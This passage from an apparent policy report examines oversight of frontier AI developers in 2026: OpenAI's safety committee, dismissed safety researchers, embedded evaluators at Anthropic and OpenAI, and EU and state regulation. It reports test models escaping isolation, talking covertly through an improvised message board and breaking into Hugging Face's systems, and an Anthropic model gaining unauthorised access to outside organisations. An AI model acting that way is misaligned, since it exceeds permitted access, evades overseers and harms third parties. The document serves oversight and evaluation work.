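A model can also do damage before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. In May a team noticed that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

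It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. No launch was imminent, so a briefing on a release would not have covered them. The committee's authority extends to development, so it could have demanded a halt to the tests if it had known about the warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The authority over development would also matter if OpenAI kept a dangerous model for its own use, because there would be no release to halt.

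Boeing has a rule that gives directors prompt notice of serious incidents. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for any escape from a test environment. Staff will not always recognise such an incident at the time, and a low reporting threshold would produce some false alarms. But even a short notice in June would have let a director ask why the tests were continuing.

### The preparedness team and a new director

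The people who assess severe risks have meanwhile moved within the organisation. When Kolter testified in May, he listed the preparedness team among several safety groups and said that about 200 people worked on safety in total. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas.

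Who reports to whom matters more to the committee than the dispute over whether the team still exists. A single head of safety can compare risks across the three areas and knows whom to call when something goes wrong. But if that person also decides what the committee hears, they can filter the findings from all three areas. Three leaders who each briefed the committee would be harder to silence, but they might all miss a danger that fell between their areas. OpenAI could get most of both benefits by keeping Jain in charge and letting the committee meet each leader without Jain present.

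In September, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

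Christiano should be able to recognise a weak test or an overconfident conclusion in a Capabilities Report, and testers may speak more freely to someone who has done similar work. If he sits only on the nonprofit's board, his appointment also meets a condition of the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second nonprofit director, besides Kolter, who is not on the corporation's board.

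He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet say much about the committee by that standard, because they don't know what its two delays achieved.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October, the week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on ways to monitor models' reasoning. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three argue that their dismissals have made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work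 with outside experts.

OpenAI's own statement of its reasons is not in the letter, but the three reply to several accusations:

- They deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
- Korbak and Balesni say they dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, and in good faith. According to the letter, the company was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
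- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says IT failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- They mention a rumour about a shared "board-level memo" and say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

This is one side of an employment dispute. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and legal reasons not to discuss the dismissals publicly. But the committee does not have to rely on either side's account, because it can require leadership to produce Balesni's messages to his managers and Wang's requests to IT, which should still exist.

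In their main requests, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, and it has since announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. They also asked it to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, because researchers currently look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. Finally, they asked it to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside organisations.

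### A dissent that management does not mention

If a reviewer at OpenAI objects to a release, but the Safety Advisory Group recommends it anyway and management leaves the objection out of its briefing, the committee could still learn of the objection in several ways. It could demand the group's file, if it thought to ask and somebody had recorded the objection there. A representative of the safety team might mention it, although OpenAI has not said who chooses the representatives. The reviewer could also approach a director. Such informal contact does happen, since Balesni says he was discussing his work on monitoring with board members. Employees can also write to the committee directly, as Korbak and colleagues did, although they did so after losing their jobs.

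An invented example suggests that routine reading of the files helps more than relying on brave employees, provided that people write their objections down. Suppose an objection is in the file, the committee reads the full file for one release in five, and one objector in ten contacts a director. If these two events are independent, the committee has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, chance of learning about the objection. If fear reduces the share of objectors who contact a director to one in 50, the chance falls to about 22%. If the committee then reads half of the files, the chance rises to 51%, and if it reads them all, to 100%.

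The Preparedness Framework gives reviewers some protection: any employee can report a suspected violation or a concern about how the company applies the rules, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The wording is broader than Anthropic's, which covers only breaches of its policy, so a tester who thinks colleagues misread the evidence could probably file a report. But the framework does not provide for sending these reports to the committee, whereas Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reports made at Anthropic.

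No public document gives the committee a say in a reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal. Leadership can also remove a dissenting member of the advisory group without dismissing them, by declining to reappoint them when their one-year term ends. State whistleblower laws may help an employee who reports a serious danger, but it would be hard to prove that the decision not to reappoint them was a punishment.

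The committee could fix part of this with its existing power to require reports. It could ask for every release briefing to include a page on which each reviewer signs a statement of support or objection, and it could meet a few reviewers alone. OpenAI could also agree to tell the committee before dismissing, demoting or declining to reappoint anyone who has objected to a release in the past year. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs might then file an objection to protect themselves. The rule should give the committee time to look into the objection before the company acts, but not a veto over the dismissal.

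## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: outside evaluators with access to internal records

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have no staff of its own to read approval files. Outside evaluators could read some of them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to let evaluators work inside their companies, though on quite different terms. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, did much of the early work.

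### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR started by checking documents. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model could secretly work against its developer.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) covered both the redactions and the argument, and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the unredacted text contained five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft was probably the most valuable of these, because it contained criticism that colleagues had written only for each other.

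In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another document, the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but did not think the report supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

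It also found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one person's missing answer to a question as a no. That person might have disagreed with those who said no, and a reader who had only the summary probably could not have noticed the error.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the first. Otherwise a company could fix a weak report after an outsider criticised it, and later readers would see a favourable review of a good report.

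In February and March, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

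### From reading documents to working inside

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first embedded assessment also took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

In July and August, staff from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

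Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised much more in September. In a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

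Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Altman's, since a company could partner with an evaluator and show it very little.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to speak to the board promptly, without the company filtering what they say, and to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests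 such as security and intellectual property. Companies, they said, should not be able to sue evaluators or cut off their funding for reaching unflattering conclusions.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment team does. They can publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

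### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is speeding up

By the time of the announcement, METR had been working inside Anthropic for two months to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check each new model.

METR spent roughly 28 person-weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

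On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
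| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

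METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement very uncertain. It thought other factors had also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Access changed the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He says the scores of unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which someone could still argue from Anthropic's public models alone.

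### The public and private versions of the August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal documents. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

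Anthropic's public statement was accurate, and the company had a reason to lean towards a figure below two. But a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the figure was well below two, when Anthropic's staff did not know whether it was above or below two.

The number matters because Anthropic's policy treats this kind of acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that from her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

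Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full Risk Report, so they could have compared the two versions in August and found the difference without METR. If any of them did and objected, the public has not heard about it. An outside evaluator with a right to publish could report the difference publicly.

### Redaction of most of the best evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's conclusion but omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed that evidence. It said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that it struggled to describe some of the redactions without revealing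 what they covered.

This differed sharply from METR's report on the four companies that spring, in which redactions had hardly affected the conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. That analysis would be among the most useful parts of the report for judging whether progress will keep speeding up.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how to do AI research twice as fast could help other companies do the same and so increase the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR was free to say that redactions had affected its findings, which at least kept the published evidence from appearing complete.

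METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. Cotra (2026) had raised this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to verify claims against an agreed standard. She added that researchers can't develop one if they have to rely on "opaque judgment", so companies should publish the evidence itself.

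Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena would let more people with a right to ask questions see the evidence, though they might not be able to interpret it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task.

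Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or secretly disobey their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI used its models internally, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

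METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, some of the tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the company's safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

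Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

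| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | About fifteen interviews for the November assessment | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others once OpenAI knows |
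| Publishing what staff say | Anthropic can redact it if it is not public | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information |
| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say that they happened and whether they mattered | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |
| Limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI can ask for delays. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
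| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

### Findings from conversations

Under the strictest of OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

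Suppose a tester tells Apollo that engineers dropped a test after a model failed it. If the failed run is in the logs, Apollo can find it and publish. But if the tester is describing an argument in a meeting that nobody wrote down, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing account. The rule therefore restricts evaluators most when records are poor, and can then keep them from publishing what they were told.

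There is still a case for this arrangement. People misremember things or repeat gossip, and OpenAI's old board got into trouble partly because it relied on second-hand accounts. A company can also fairly ask to check factual statements about itself before an outsider publishes them. But it could do that through a right of reply printed next to the finding, without being able to block the finding.

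Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had to defend their dealings with outsiders.

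### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it and the partners were credible. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the promise, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating to the accord's weaker commitment.

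The assessors support his factual claims. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

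By early December Apollo had complained too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). With so little to examine, Apollo might be unable to say whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions.

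Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, answered that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The claim about standards is weak, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. The expectation of deeper relationships is more plausible, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If they do, Altman will have kept at least part of his promise, though late.

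### Equal access and someone to complain to

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their proposals on 21 September, between the pledges and the first formal terms. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices:

- which systems and practices the evaluators examine
- whether they gather information from infrastructure, people, documents or all three
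- whether the assessment has a fixed length, a flexible one, or never stops
- whether it happens when the company likes, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced
- what terms govern access, security, independence and legal protection
- how much the evaluators publish, from nothing to a detailed report
- where they can take a serious concern.

They recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company should also grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. With a fixed list of materials, evaluators get only what somebody thought of in advance, and the most worrying document may be one they don't suspect exists. An employee would come across it in a meeting or a shared folder.

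Parity is also easier to check than a vague promise of "deep access". An evaluator can ask a risk assessor at the company to open their files, then try to open the same files. By this test, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to parity, while OpenAI's current terms clearly do not.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company make one senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should then go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust. Eventually, evaluators should be able to take the most serious cases to a government body if everything else has failed.

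Transluce's agreement already includes much of this. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that doesn't work. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models, which Transluce can't make public. That makes up for some of the secrecy, provided the committee's members have time to read the findings. The published terms do not mention a government body.

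Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators who find a bad test during a six-week visit can't tell whether the company later fixed it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that hosting evaluators takes staff time and may delay other work, and they suggest that companies appoint a liaison to coordinate each review. A liaison would save trouble, but Boeing showed the disadvantage when two of its employees handled every request from the 2024 expert panel. The liaison should arrange access without deciding which requests to answer.

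### Is METR independent enough?

The writer SE Gyges answered this question with a flat no in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. Gyges had three main objections.

The first was METR's closeness to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

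METR was also too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic had thousands. Finally, Anthropic could take away any power METR had. METR's staff know that an AI company can dismiss them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

METR's work since then partly answers the first objection. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and later told the public that the August report had given too reassuring an impression. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have done neither. But neither finding did Anthropic much harm. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, and Amodei had already named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern. A better test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic wants to release it.

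Staff numbers are a constraint, but adding people would not be enough. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012 and still missed the London trades. The AI Evaluator Forum proposes embedding several organisations at each company and letting them say where they disagree. An evaluator with friends at the company might then hesitate to overlook something that another evaluator would report.

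Neither company's terms remove the third objection. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, journalists and customers would notice, and Amodei would have to explain why he had broken a public commitment. That prospect deters Anthropic, but less than a law would. Evaluators could also soften a report slightly to avoid a quarrel, and nobody outside would know. Legally required audits, or contracts that guarantee access for several years, would make it harder for a company to remove evaluators who criticize it.

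### Protecting companies' secrets

Charnock and colleagues concede that evaluators working on site will encounter more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident. To reduce this risk, they suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, seating them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take home, and making them wait before they join a competitor. But a company can guard its most sensitive systems better if evaluators use its machines on site than if it sends them copies.

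Evaluators are targets for attackers too. According to METR (2026), in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a lot of its credits. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

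A subtler problem is that METR is evaluating two rivals at once on the public's behalf. It has seen Anthropic's internal data on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and will now examine OpenAI's largest training run. METR's staff could reveal information without meaning to, because someone who knows what worked at one company may find it hard not to react when the other tries something different. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Separate METR teams for the two companies would also help, but would stretch a small staff further and lose some of the benefit of comparing the companies.

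Companies may also fear that evaluators will find wrongdoing and that a court will later demand the evaluators' notes. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on how to handle such demands. Prosecutors can obtain the underlying documents even if a company refuses evaluators for this reason, just as they can if it keeps safety records from its directors.

### Sign-offs, models and safeguards

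So far these evaluators have mostly examined models, safeguards and the arguments for safety, not the decisions to approve a release. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to examining those decisions, because executives rely on the reports when deciding on deployments and METR also saw a draft of the colleagues' criticism. But METR's main findings are about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An overseer would still want to know who approved the report, whether anyone objected, and what conditions were attached to the approval.

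OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use. Transluce will read safety case documents, and Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. These documents and records may well mention approvals, but the tasks OpenAI and the assessors describe are about how models behave and whether tests and monitors work. An assessor could complete any of these tasks without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group was divided over a launch.

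That is a sensible place for technical experts to start. A complete set of signatures won't make a dangerous model safe, and few directors could look for deception in a training run themselves. But some failures come from people's decisions. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity but advised that the test could continue. An evaluator who tested only the monitoring software might have concluded that it worked, since somebody had noticed the activity. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators also check whether staff pass on and review such warnings properly. Evaluators who did so would have found that advice and the people who gave it.

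Anthropic's arrangement could already cover approvals, because Amodei's pledge includes checking that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. METR could choose a few recent releases, ask for each one's sign-off and any objections, and compare the dates and model versions with the deployment logs. This would take far less expertise than estimating how fast research is accelerating. Anthropic could have Accenture check the dates and signatures, since its consultants may be better suited to that than METR's researchers, and leave METR to judge whether the evidence behind each signature was sound.

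## What the law lets regulators read in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI can dismiss the evaluators they invited, but they can't dismiss regulators. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest developers to give a public authority some information about their models' risks. Under the AI Act, officials can demand most of an approval record, while the three states rely mainly on summaries.

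The state laws are similar. Each applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the developer has no office there.

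| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Sent unasked | A report on each model, and serious incidents | Summaries of internal-use risks, and critical incidents | As in California, plus ownership details | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
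| Summary or record | Detailed report by the company, unredacted | Summary | Summary | Summary, and an auditor's account |
| On request | Documents, other information and access to the model | No power in the Act | No power in the Act, but the regulator can add reporting duties | The audit report, still redacted |
| Retention | Ten years for the main technical documents | Five years for text redacted from published documents | As in California | As in California. The full audit report lasts as long as the model is deployed, plus five years |

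### The EU's model reports

The AI Act is binding. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the European Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta refused to in 2025.

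A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it decided to go ahead. It also includes test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check some of the evidence themselves. The company can't redact the office's copy unless a national security law requires it. To release a model sooner, a company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before officials see the test results.

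The company still writes this report, and the Code does not require it to include individual reviewers' opinions. However, the Code does usually require an outside opinion. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

The AI Office can also request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for an incomplete or misleading answer. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million, whereas the most that California can recover for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

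The Code's ten-year retention period covers descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, so they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code. A reviewer's objection could well count as part of such a decision, but the Code doesn't mention objections.

The Code also gives directors a source of information other than the executives who approve releases. A company must assign someone to assess whether its risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the management body or an equivalent such as the board, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). The company can choose its internal auditors or an outside firm. The assessment covers the company's processes in general, so it may not mention a particular launch.

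### The AI Office's first requests

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask developers for information informally. It now has formal powers, but the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the office to use its formal powers where the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, but gives the date as 1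 September.

Two of the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that officials asked about the break-in at Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. Without the power to make a formal request, the office would have had to rely on those documents or ask the companies to volunteer more.

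Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that most of its duties concern models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's models were still in testing. The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. Its spokesman said in September that it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU has postponed part of the AI Act, but the delay applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, and does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*).

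### California's summaries and anonymous reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer launches a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services one additional document, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

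The office has no power under SB 53 to ask for the assessment behind the summary. The attorney general can sue over a violation and could seek documents in the lawsuit or through general investigative powers, but would first need a reason to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

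SB 53's retention rule is also narrow. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted text for five years, but the law sets no retention period for documents that were never meant for publication, such as internal dissents.

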